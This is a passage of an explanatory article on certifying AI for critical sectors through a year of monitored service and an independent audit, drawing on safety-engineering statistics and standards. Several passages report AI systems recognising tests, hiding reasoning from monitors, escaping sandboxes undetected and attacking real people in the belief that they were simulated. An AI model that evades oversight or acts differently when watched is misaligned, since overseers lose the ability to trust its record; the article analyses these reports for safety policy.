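# Requiring a year of real-world use and an independent audit before AI is certified for critical sectors

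## What the requirement asks for, and why

A service-record requirement allows an authority to certify an artificial intelligence (AI) system for a critical sector, such as hospitals or power grids, only after the system has worked in real conditions for a minimum period, typically twelve months. The system's performance must be measured throughout that period, and an outside body must then audit both the system and its record. Aviation authorities and industrial safety standards bodies gave weight to past service long before anyone suggested doing so for AI. The argument for extending the idea to AI is that laboratory tests leave out much of what happens once people depend on a system.

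No country appears to have enacted all three parts together for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, compared 24 countries on 130 indicators as of 31 August 2026. The indicators include legal duties to assess systems before deployment and supervise them afterwards, but none covers a minimum period of real use, so the survey is only weak evidence that no country requires one. Some countries do have separate parts of the rule. More than 40% had "relatively stable arrangements" for independent verification and continuing compliance review, though only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. The United States has no general rule requiring organisations that deploy AI to monitor it against the conditions of its approval (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, *Closing the AI Trust Gap*,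 2026).

### The three parts and the terms

The year of use produces a track record, a documented history of how much people used one version of the system, under what conditions, and what went wrong. A system in a hospital or control room has to handle whatever inputs arise, including ones nobody thought to include in a laboratory test.

How much a year's record shows depends on how hard people look for failures. Suppose a hospital's triage software ranks a very sick patient too low, and a nurse quietly moves the patient up the list. Unless the correction is captured, the record will leave out that failure. Continuous monitoring is meant to catch such cases by measuring a system throughout its use, with alarms and a duty to act on them. The technique is still new for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists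 critical national infrastructure and financial services among the high-stakes settings where such agents may work. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring methods as poorly understood.

The audit adds a reviewer who has no incentive to make the results look good. An auditor can check that the log belongs to the version being certified, that nobody removed embarrassing incidents from it, and that the trial conditions match those of the intended use. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the oversight of advanced AI into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after incidents. A service-record rule requires a year of operation before the final audit, so the auditor can investigate real incidents as well as examine the model.

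Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets set requirements for a stated use. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), treats independent evaluation as a precondition of certification and describes mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. Many schemes are less strict. *AI Certification* (2021) surveyed the field and found both voluntary and mandatory programmes, and it criticises most of them for making no adjustment for sectors such as healthcare and transport. The service-record rule is mandatory and sector-specific.

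A critical sector is one in which the failure of a service can endanger lives or cut many people off from something essential. Legal lists of these sectors differ. The draft of the EU's AI Act described in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) included the operation of critical infrastructure among its high-risk uses, along with education, employment, law enforcement and migration. A certificate has to name the use as well as the sector, because uses within a sector can carry very different risks. One hospital may use AI both to plan its laundry and to adjust its ventilators.

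Assessments differ by who carries them out:

- In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own product.
- In a second-party assessment, a customer, or a consultant working for the customer, examines a product that the customer uses or means to buy.
- In a third-party assessment or audit, the examiner neither built nor uses the system and has no stake in the result.

The service-record rule requires a third party because a hospital, like the vendor, has a reason to find that a system works once it has paid for it and trained its staff. This is true even though the hospital knows its own wards better than any outsider does. Current practice often falls short of the rule. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) describes most AI audits as ad hoc, commissioned by the vendor and non-binding.

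### What laboratory tests miss

A test set contains a finite number of cases that someone chose. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time when researchers changed the syntax slightly without changing the meaning. A test with a single wording of each request would have missed this. Real users supply new wordings every day, along with misspelled names, blurred scans and half-completed forms.

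Other faults appear only when a model is used with other equipment. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, argues for certifying them before public use. It identifies two problems that rules for ordinary software are likely to miss: differences between simulation and reality, since simulators only approximate friction, light and wear, and incompatibility between hardware and software. Hospitals can have similar compatibility problems without robots. A model trained on laboratory results in one unit of measurement may receive them in another from a different records system, and testing the model alone would not reveal the mismatch.

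People are even harder to simulate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a model's real effects depend on who uses it, for what purpose and with what oversight, and that people use systems in ways their makers did not foresee. A nurse who has seen many false alarms may start dismissing alarms, and a bank clerk may treat a suggested credit limit as an instruction. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, similarly told NTIA that audits before deployment may not capture how a system behaves in a particular setting.

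The trial lasts twelve months so that it covers conditions that recur each year. Electricity demand peaks in summer and winter, hospitals have an influenza season, and banks close their books at the end of the year. A trial from April to September would miss all of these except the summer peak. A full year also leaves time for drift, a change in a system's inputs or surroundings that alters its performance. Still, a year contains only one winter, which may be mild, and a trading system can easily run for twelve months without a financial crisis.

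A newer reason for the requirement is that some large language models, and some agents built on them, can recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

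A model can notice that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic has looked for a link between the two with interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, against 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these numbers from Anthropic's own documentation and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. On this evidence, a good test score is less trustworthy than it looks, but nobody has measured by how much.

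Real-world use only partly solves the problem of models behaving differently when they think they are being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. So a model can mistake the real world for a test, and a capable model may do the same during a year of close observation. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote down markedly less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. This problem doesn't arise for a network that reads X-rays or forecasts electricity demand, because it has no concept of being tested. For those systems, the reason to require a field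 record is to see how they perform with real inputs, integration, users and seasons.

### What a failure-free year can prove

Suppose a system makes n decisions in its year. Each has the same unknown probability p of failing, and each is independent of the rest. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. A fairly unreliable system can get through a year by luck, so the useful quantity is the largest p that a clean record still leaves believable. At 95% confidence, we stop believing in a value of p once it would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The limit satisfies

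(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

A system with 200,000 decisions and no failures therefore has an upper bound on its failure rate of 3/200,000, or 1 in 67,000. At that rate, it would average three failures a year but still have a one in twenty chance of a year with none. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/200,000, or 1 in 42,000. A rate of 1 in 67,000 may be acceptable for sorting appointment letters but would be alarming in a system that sets drug doses.

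A twelve-month period does not set a tolerable failure rate, so somebody has to set one before a record can pass or fail. Levy and Perl find no such number in any major AI framework, whether in the EU, the United States or China. They contrast this with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per working hour. Supporting that figure with failure-free operation alone would take about three billion hours, or some 342,000 units running day and night for a year. Aviation relies heavily on analysing the design and controlling how engineers write and check the software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) similarly warns that confidence in very low failure rates for driverless cars may need an infeasible amount of failure-free driving.

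*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) observes that most companies anywhere near their safety target will see no potentially fatal failures in testing. A developer just short of the target and one far better than it may therefore both record zero such failures. The paper proposes combining the road record statistically with evidence about how the developer built and verified the vehicle's simpler safety subsystems, so that the safety case does not rest on the road record alone.

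The bound depends on exposure, which is the amount of use a record covers and can vary widely between records that each span one calendar year. For example, a fault might cause an average of one failure per 1,000 unit-years, where a unit-year is one installation running for one year. If 100 units run for a year, the expected number of failures is 0.1, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. The authority would see no failures and grant the certificate more than 90% of the time. If 20,000 sites then installed the system, the same fault would cause about 20 failures a year.

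| Units running for one year | Chance that the fault appears | 95% upper bound if no failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1 failure per 33 unit-years |
| 500 | 39% | 1 failure per 167 unit-years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 failure per 334 unit-years |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1 failure per 1,000 unit-years |

A rule that fixes the twelve months and leaves the number of units open would accept any row of this table.

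The same formula holds for laboratory tests, and a developer can often run 200,000 test cases much faster than a hospital can make 200,000 decisions. Field use is still valuable because the bound applies only to the operating conditions behind the record, meaning the mix of inputs, users and surroundings. A year in the field provides a sample from actual use. Levy and Perl, who want regulators to certify systems by statistical sampling before deployment, concede that the reliability of such methods depends on how well the tester draws the sample.

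The derivation also makes assumptions that real records may not fully meet. The failure rate must stay constant, but a software update or a hidden design fault can change it. Decisions must also be independent, yet a triage system may assess the same patient six times in an hour and be wrong each time for the same reason. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that independence is at best an approximation for successive decisions by a vehicle's software.

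Salako and Muhammad are more worried about missing detail in the log. In their worked example, a safety monitor in a driverless car makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong: two needless interventions and two missed hazards. An assessor who saw only "four failures" in the log could not tell whether the monitor had missed four hazards or none. Salako and Muhammad show mathematically that assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A service-record rule would therefore have to require the log to record at least the type of each failure and the conditions in which it happened.

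Undetected failures weaken the bound most directly. If monitoring catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n, and the 200,000 clean decisions support no more than 1 in 33,000. Monitors may be catching a shrinking share of advanced agents' failures. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In one experiment, they told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for models tested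 earlier. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for this artificial test, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. The 45% is therefore not an estimate of what a hospital's monitor would miss, but it is a reason to test the monitor before treating a lack of alarms as evidence that nothing failed.

### How a system can earn a record it needs in advance

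Taken literally, the requirement is circular, because a system can't enter hospitals until it has a record of use in hospitals. NTIA notes a concern that mandatory certification before release gives incumbents an advantage. A year's wait would probably add to that advantage, because an established supplier has other income and already has customers who might host a trial. There are four usual ways to avoid the circularity, and each gives up something the year was supposed to provide.

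A developer can begin with lower-stakes work. A model meant for emergency triage might spend its year sorting routine referrals, and a grid controller might manage the heating of a few office buildings. Mistakes do less harm there, and exposure builds up quickly, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to routine referrals and office heating. Emergency patients are sicker, their records are less complete, and staff have minutes to decide, so the authority would have to argue separately that the low failure rate carries over.

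In silent running, the system receives live inputs from the ward or the grid and logs what it would have done, while staff decide as before without seeing its output. This tests the system in its real setting without the danger of anyone acting on its errors. It provides good evidence about unusual inputs, seasonal changes and some integration faults, but none about how people respond to the system's advice, because nobody receives any. Scoring the log can also be difficult. If the system would have sent home a patient whom the doctors kept in, nobody can observe how that patient would have fared at home.

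In supervised use, the system acts and a person can overrule it, so the test now includes users. But when the person intervenes, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a car's safety monitor that orders the brakes on. A safe outcome afterwards does not establish that braking was necessary. The assessor has to use the logs to reconstruct what would have happened without it, often by simulating how other drivers would have reacted, and the answer is only as good as that simulation. The record also reflects the combined performance of the person and the machine. If the certificate later allows the machine to work alone, the authority is approving an arrangement that the year did not test. A supervisor's alertness also varies over twelve months, and it may well fade as correct outputs accumulate.

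Provisional approval is a time-limited permission to operate while the evidence for full approval is collected. Only this kind of approval can produce a record of how the system performs in its actual job, with real consequences. Saparning's proposal includes a version with conditions such as extra logging, a mandatory human veto or faster reassessment, which the authority can suspend after a serious incident or drift. However, patients, passengers and customers carry the risk before the evidence exists. Approval may also be harder to withdraw in practice once a hospital has reorganised its work around the software.

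Expanding in stages can limit that risk. Salako and Muhammad cite Bishop and colleagues' method of confidence bootstrapping, in which a fleet starts small and each period of safe operation supports a firmer prediction about the next. The rule of three gives a rough idea of how slowly such a fleet should grow. After n uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so m more uses could bring 3m/n failures on average. If a developer has run 100 units for a year without a failure and adds ten more for the next year, it could expect at most 0.3 failures from the new units, at 95% confidence. Adding 1,000 units at once would raise that limit to 30 failures.

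## Industrial safety software: when past use counts as evidence

Engineers who build safety equipment for chemical plants, factories and cars already have rules for giving credit to past use. The main source is IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. ISO 26262 is the equivalent for cars. Under both standards, manufacturers normally follow prescribed methods of design and testing from the start of a project. If a product was developed another way, the manufacturer can try to show that it is "proven in use", meaning that it has run for long enough, in similar enough conditions and with few enough failures. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an engineering blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, explains that the ordinary path is called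 route 1S in IEC 61508 and the proven-in-use path is called route 2S.

The second path exists because companies like to reuse software that already works. IEC (2016) notes that engineers often prefer existing software to writing their own, even when the new application differs slightly from the original. Much of the argument over "proven in use" is about how small that difference must be.

### The one-year minimums

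The final draft of IEC 61508's second part, IEC (1999), lists "field experience" alongside several kinds of testing and analysis as a technique for checking a system, and grades the effectiveness of each technique as low or high. For the low grade, a product needs 10,000 hours of operation, at least a year's experience with at least ten devices in different applications, and no safety-critical failures. Ten devices could reach 10,000 hours in a year by each running less than three hours a day.

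The high grade requires 10 million hours, two years of experience, and documentation of every change to the product, including minor ones. Reaching 10 million hours in two years would take about 570 devices running continuously.

The low grade requires only modest evidence. By the rule of three, 10,000 hours without a failure can only support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 per hour. A device running all year at that rate would be expected to fail two or three times. Schlummer (2012), in *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise*, a German doctoral thesis on proven-in-use claims in the car industry, cites a higher requirement of 100,000 hours from another part of IEC 61508, again with ten systems and one year. That still only supports a claim that the rate is below 3 in 100,000 per hour.

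For cars, Schlummer describes the 2010 draft of ISO 26262, which requires observing each unit over at least one year of operation. Carmakers without better data usually assume that a car runs for 400 hours a year, much less than equipment in a factory. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), keeps the proven-in-use argument, but ISO has marked that edition for revision.

Hours of use alone are not enough under either standard. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021), guidance from an industry group, lists the minimum a user must have, including a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable, and records of each device's operating hours and firmware versions. The user also needs evidence about the manufacturer's quality controls and proof that somebody regularly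 reviews the failure data. A hospital could keep the same records for an AI system, though it would depend on the vendor to report version changes honestly.

### Safety levels and the hours each one needs

IEC 61508 assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how much risk the function has to remove. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) gives the limits on dangerous failures for functions that work continuously. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates how many failure-free hours would support a claim that software meets each limit.

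The calculation resembles the one for separate decisions. At a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). For a confidence level C, the record must be long enough that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 1 − C chance of staying clean. Solving for T gives

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ,

which is about 3/λ at 95% confidence, 4.6/λ at 99% and 1.2/λ at 70%.

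| Level | Highest rate of dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Clean hours for 99% confidence | Units running all year for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |

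The 10,000-hour minimum is therefore one-thirtieth of the hours needed for SIL 1. IEC 61508's own table can be stricter than this one. Analog Devices reproduces that table's SIL 2 figure of 30 million hours by using the lowest failure rate in the SIL 2 band instead of the highest, possibly because a single component should account for only a tenth of the failures allowed for the whole safety function.

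Some safety functions act only in an emergency, and for these the limit applies to each demand. SIL 2 then allows at most one failure in 100 demands, and showing this at 95% confidence takes 300 demands without a failure. If a plant needs its emergency shutdown once a year, that is 300 plant-years of experience. An AI system that handles rare emergencies on a power grid would build up evidence just as slowly, however many hours it ran between emergencies.

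ISO 26262 uses its own levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, and requires only 70% confidence. In the draft that Schlummer analyses, ASIL A requires a rate below 1 per 10 million hours, which takes 12 million clean hours to show. ASIL B and C each take 120 million, and ASIL D takes 1.2 billion. If each car is driven 400 hours a year, collecting those hours in one year would take 30,000 cars for ASIL A, 300,000 for ASIL B or C, and 3 million for ASIL D.

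The lower confidence level makes it much easier for a part to pass. A car part whose true failure rate is exactly one per 10 million hours has a 30% chance of running for 12 million hours without a failure, but only a 5% chance of running for 30 million. A part that fails twice as often as the limit allows would still pass the 12-million-hour test about 9% of the time.

The car standard also allows failures if the record is long enough. One relevant incident raises the ASIL A requirement from 12 million hours to about 24 million, and four raise it to 59 million. Analog Devices mentions a stricter view that a design fault is never acceptable, so the manufacturer should fix it and restart the count from zero. For a newer product with no incidents yet, the draft permits an interim claim at three times the normal rate, which cuts the hours needed to a third. Schlummer points out that the draft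 gives no reason for the factor of three.

Schlummer's larger objection is to the assumption of a constant failure rate. Field studies have found that complex electronic components can fail much more often early in life. In that case the rate starts above the limit and later falls below it, and the draft contains no method for comparing a falling rate with a fixed limit. An AI system's failure rate could fall in the same way as staff learn its quirks and technicians fix faulty connections. A one-year average would then understate the failure rate in the first month and overstate the later rate.

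Few companies have records good enough for this. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Squair, 2013) quotes in full a 2013 discussion among safety engineers. In it, Peter Ladkin wrote that most people considered it implausible that a company would have enough data of the right quality even for SIL 2. Bertrand Ricque of the French defence company Sagem added that he knew of no manufacturer in the industries behind the standard with a solid process for collecting data from its users, though he thought the users were better organised.

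Pooling records from many sites can help. Schlummer describes a database run by NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the chemical and process industries. The database draws on long observation of about 40,000 protective devices at some 40 companies. Hospitals could combine their logs of triage software in a similar way, as long as they ran the same version of the same software and used the same definition of failure.

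The safety level also affects who may assess the software. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2015) explains that an independent person is enough at SIL 1, but an independent organisation is needed at SIL 4. A large company can use an internal organisation if its management and resources are separate from the development team's. This is weaker than a third-party audit because the assessor still belongs to the company that wants the approval.

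### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Habli and colleagues summarise two papers from the early 1990s which argued that nobody can demonstrate very low software failure rates by running the software. In one of them, Butler and Finelli argued that this holds whether testers treat the program as a sealed box or examine its inner workings. They estimated that quantifying a rate below one failure in a billion hours would take 114,155 years, which is one billion hours on a single machine. Reaching 95% confidence would take three times as long.

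Littlewood and Strigini explained why this is harder for software than for hardware. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from records of similar valves, but software often does something new, so there is less past experience to draw on. Software failures come from design faults, which are difficult to avoid. A small change in input can also cause a large change in output. A bridge that carries 10 tonnes will normally carry 9, but a program that handles the inputs 9 and 11 correctly may still fail at 10. Language models can show the same sensitivity, for example to the small syntax changes that Levy and Perl describe.

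A short calculation shows how little a clean record promises about the future. Suppose that before the trial, every failure rate λ seems equally plausible. After t clean hours, high rates have become less believable, and the probability density of λ is t × e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of s more clean hours over all possible rates gives

∫ e^(−λs) × t × e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s), with λ running from zero to infinity.

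After t clean hours, the odds of another t clean hours are only even. For 95% confidence, the further clean period s can be no more than t/19, so a clean year supports about 19 more days for the same number of units. This result assumes no other knowledge at the start, and good evidence about the design would improve the odds.

Habli and colleagues report that testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per hour. They also cite case studies based on operating data that suggest some software has achieved rates below 1 in 10 million. These findings are compatible because software can be very reliable, but the evidence tends to come only after many customers have used it for years. The approving authority needs that evidence beforehand.

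Safety standards mostly deal with this by prescribing how developers must work, with more rigorous design reviews, tests and proofs at higher safety levels. Habli and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because a good process does not guarantee a good product. They quote McDermid, who found that the evidence does not support a link between stricter processes and lower failure rates, though he did not regard this finding as conclusive. So neither kind of evidence is sufficient for the highest levels, and an assessor has to combine them.

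*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) offers one way to do so. It uses the probability that the software contains no faults, estimated from the quality of its development. Fault-free software never fails, however long it runs, so the chance of trouble-free service is at least as high as that probability. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that a program has no faults, and any fault would cause a failure about once in 1,000 uses. If the program then completes 3,000 uses without failing, their confidence should rise to over 99%, because a faulty program would have had only a 5% chance of doing so. But if a fault would cause a failure only about once in a million uses, the same record leaves their confidence at about 90%.

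The paper applies this approach to airliners. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, while test flights before certification might number only 1,000. The tests cannot support a prediction about the type's whole life, but they may be enough for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then support a prediction about the next six, with a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues' confidence bootstrapping uses the same logic; the paper adds that most of the initial confidence comes from the design evidence.

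### Whether running hours say anything about design faults

All these calculations treat software failures as random, but software does not wear out as a bearing does. Its failures are systematic, meaning that the fault is in the design from the beginning and causes a failure whenever its trigger occurs. Squair therefore argued that running hours are irrelevant to software safety. If testing missed a fatal fault and conditions at a particular plant never trigger it, the software could run there for a thousand years without a problem. By this reasoning, there is no reason to demand a million hours instead of one.

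Schäbe and Braband, who work for the German certification company TÜV Rheinland and for Siemens, give a mathematical answer in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015). They describe a program as a fixed mapping from its inputs, including all earlier inputs, to an output. Most input sequences lead to a correct output, but a small set leads to a wrong one. Nobody controls the order in which the plant supplies inputs, so the harmful sequences occur at irregular times even though the program itself is deterministic. If several faults are each triggered rarely and independently, and conditions remain stable, the total count of failures approaches a Poisson process, the usual model for rare events that occur at a constant average rate. The hours in the table above depend on this model.

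On this account, running hours measure how much of its surroundings the software has encountered. A fault that a plant triggers once every 500 hours on average would probably not appear in one hour but almost certainly would within 5,000, which is a good reason to prefer the longer record. Squair is still right about a fault that the plant never triggers. The record is sound evidence for that plant, but a buyer can't use it to rule out the fault at another plant where the trigger occurs.

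Squair also asked whether 300 hours in one setting should count the same as 100 hours in each of three. The answer depends on where the software will be used next. If the certificate is limited to large city hospitals, 300 hours in such hospitals are better evidence, but if it also covers rural clinics, those hours would leave out part of the intended use.

Ladkin and Littlewood accept the statistical approach in principle but attach conditions that most service records would fail:

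- The outcome of each run must not depend on earlier runs. Usually this means that the software returns to a known starting state.
- The probability of failure must stay constant over time.
- The log must contain every failure, including any that another failure concealed, and no false ones.
- Future inputs must have the same distribution as the recorded ones.
- Nothing unnoticed in the surroundings may be influencing the result.

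They illustrate the last condition with a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Despite this dependence, its service record would have looked excellent until someone used the program near a jammer.

Their example for the condition about inputs is software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history because they are not normal use. A new customer's inputs match that history, except that its equipment occasionally sends the combination by accident, and each time the safety function stops.

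Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the distributions must be identical, not merely similar. They consider a customer with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, more than three times what SIL 3 requires, and say they cannot see how the customer could ever demonstrate such a match. Schäbe and Braband require only that the assumptions be plausible and hold approximately, as long as the environment is typical and has not changed significantly.

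The stricter reading would exclude almost every AI record, because no hospital can prove that next year's patients will follow last year's distribution. The looser reading is workable but depends heavily on an assessor's judgement of what counts as similar. As a sensible compromise, an AI certificate could name the conditions the record covered and require monitoring for departures from them.

Some AI systems also fit the first condition much better than others. A network that reads each X-ray separately keeps nothing from earlier images. But an agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks may fail because of a note it stored months earlier, so its tasks are not independent trials and the hours in the table do not apply to it directly.

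### Changed conditions: Ariane 5 and the Therac-25

The best-known failure of reused software occurred on 4 June 1996, on the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket. Its engineers had reused an entire navigation subsystem from Ariane 4, which had a good flight record. Schäbe and Braband say the engineers did less testing because of an informal proven-in-use argument.

The fault lay in how the software converted numbers from one format to another. To limit the load on the computer, the Ariane 4 programmers had protected four variables against values that were too large and left three unprotected. One of the three was related to the rocket's horizontal motion. The programmers believed its value could never become too large, and on Ariane 4 it never did. Ariane 5 accelerated faster horizontally, so the value exceeded its range, the conversion failed, and both the main and the backup computer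 crashed. They sent out diagnostic data, which the autopilot treated as real measurements of position and speed.

The backup did not help because it ran the same software and received the same inputs. Duplicate hardware protects against random faults because two parts seldom wear out at the same time, but a systematic fault affects both copies at once. Running two copies of one AI model would not protect against systematic faults either.

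Schäbe and Braband assume 116 Ariane 4 missions of about one hour each, including missions after 1996, with no error from this component. Even that generous record supports only a failure rate below 1 in 39 per hour. A longer record would not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, because the software could have flown on Ariane 4 a million times without meeting a value in the range that Ariane 5 produced. This is the situation Squair described.

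*Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) offers a different lesson from the same accident. Loebl had reviewed a company's claim, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that its software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. According to the notes from that review, Ariane 5's software performed exactly as specified. If failure is defined as a departure from the specification, a log would therefore have recorded nothing wrong until the rocket was lost.

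Conditions can also change when the equipment and its location stay the same. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults occurred only when the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the early record came from people too slow to trigger the fault. An AI system may face a similar change as its users become quicker, more trusting or more inventive, and a one-year trial would include their least experienced months.

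Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first incident, and for simplicity they treat these as 50,000 incident-free operating hours. SIL 1 requires 300,000. By the rule of three, 50,000 incident-free treatments would have supported claiming an incident rate no lower than 6 in 100,000. On the same rough estimates, there had been about 100,000 treatments and six incidents by January 1987, which is the same rate. In this case, anyone who had calculated the upper bound, instead of just noting the lack of accidents, would have had fair warning.

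Small hardware changes can also matter. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, describes a hypothetical temperature sensor whose software has run for over half a million hours in 100 devices without a dangerous failure. That is more than enough for SIL 1 at 95% confidence. The supplier then has to replace some secondary chips because the old ones are no longer available, and sells the sensor to a plant that often runs at extreme temperatures.

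The new chips produce more error signals in the heat. The software can handle these errors, but it had never received four at once, and when it does, the memory set aside for logging them overflows. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, although SIL 1 allows only one dangerous failure in more than ten years. The assessor had judged the old and new conditions "sufficiently similar" because both were within the sensor's specification. The fault was also in the logging software, which should have recorded the failure.

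### When an AI model changes every few months

A service record applies only to the version that was used. Schäbe and Braband say that a component usually has to be treated as a different one after a bug fix. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) considers the proven-in-use route acceptable for machine learning in safety-critical work, but only if the software file and the processor chip stay exactly the same and have been in use for at least a year. It warns that these conditions can stop developers from improving a model quickly by retraining it.

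Commercial AI models often change much faster than the standards allow for. AISI's security incident in July 2026 involved Mythos 5, and by December the institute was reporting on Mythos 5.2. If certification had required twelve months' use of one version, Mythos 5 could have qualified only if a customer kept using it after its successor appeared. New versions may also behave differently. Mythos 5.2 escaped AISI's weakest sandbox undetected far more often than earlier models did, so a monitor's success against one model is poor evidence that it will work against the next.

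Dropping the one-year minimum and counting only hours of use would help large suppliers more than small ones. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10 million hours with 95% confidence, a supplier needs 3,400 units if a version lasts for a year, but about 13,700 if it lasts for three months. A company with 200 installations would collect about 440,000 hours in those three months, which is enough for SIL 1 but far too few for SIL 2.

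Under the ISO 26262 draft described by Schlummer, new calibration or configuration data count as a change to the product if they could affect a safety goal. The manufacturer must also examine changes around the product, such as a new mounting position or an update to a part that interacts with it. If the analysis shows that a change definitely has no effect on the safety of the whole system, the existing record of use remains valid. For an AI system, equivalent changes would include a new alarm threshold, revised standing instructions to a language model, and an update to the database it searches, all of which can alter the output without changing the model.

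Engineers have some methods for carrying evidence over to a new version, though they suit ordinary software better than neural networks. Ladkin's fictional supplier divides its sensor software into measuring and logging parts. It rewrites the logging part, leaves the measuring part unchanged, and analyses how the two interact. It also proves mathematically that the measuring part meets its specification. The supplier can then make a reasoned case for the new version, but it cannot claim the old hours for the whole product. In Ladkin's example, it collects 300,000 failure-free hours with the new version before claiming SIL 1 on statistical grounds.

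Retraining can change numbers throughout a neural network, so it may leave no part unchanged. The ordinary software around the model, such as a limiter on the drug doses it can order, stays the same. But that software's past record still needs careful interpretation, because a new model may send the limiter requests it has never had to handle.

Reliability-growth models instead let the failure rate change as developers remove faults. Schäbe and Braband mention them as the alternative once software has changed. These models are most convincing when each fix removes a fault and rarely adds one. Retraining offers less assurance of that, since it can improve one kind of case and worsen another. Ladkin and Littlewood also cite work by Bishop that puts an upper bound on the expected number of failures and accidents. The bound accounts for engineers correcting the faults they find and for other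 safeguards stopping some failures from becoming accidents. It could help an authority judge how much harm a sequence of updates might do, even if it cannot establish a low failure rate for the latest version.

A developer could also run the new version on the inputs recorded during the old version's year. If the new version gives the correct output for all 200,000 recorded decisions, the bound of 1 in 67,000 also applies to it under those conditions. This only works if the developer did not train the new version on those records and somebody can tell whether each new output is correct. The test suits an X-ray reader or a demand forecaster quite well. It is much weaker for an agent, because a different first action would have changed what followed, and the recording contains only what followed the old version's action.

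## Airliners: a year of service before longer flights, and the 737 MAX

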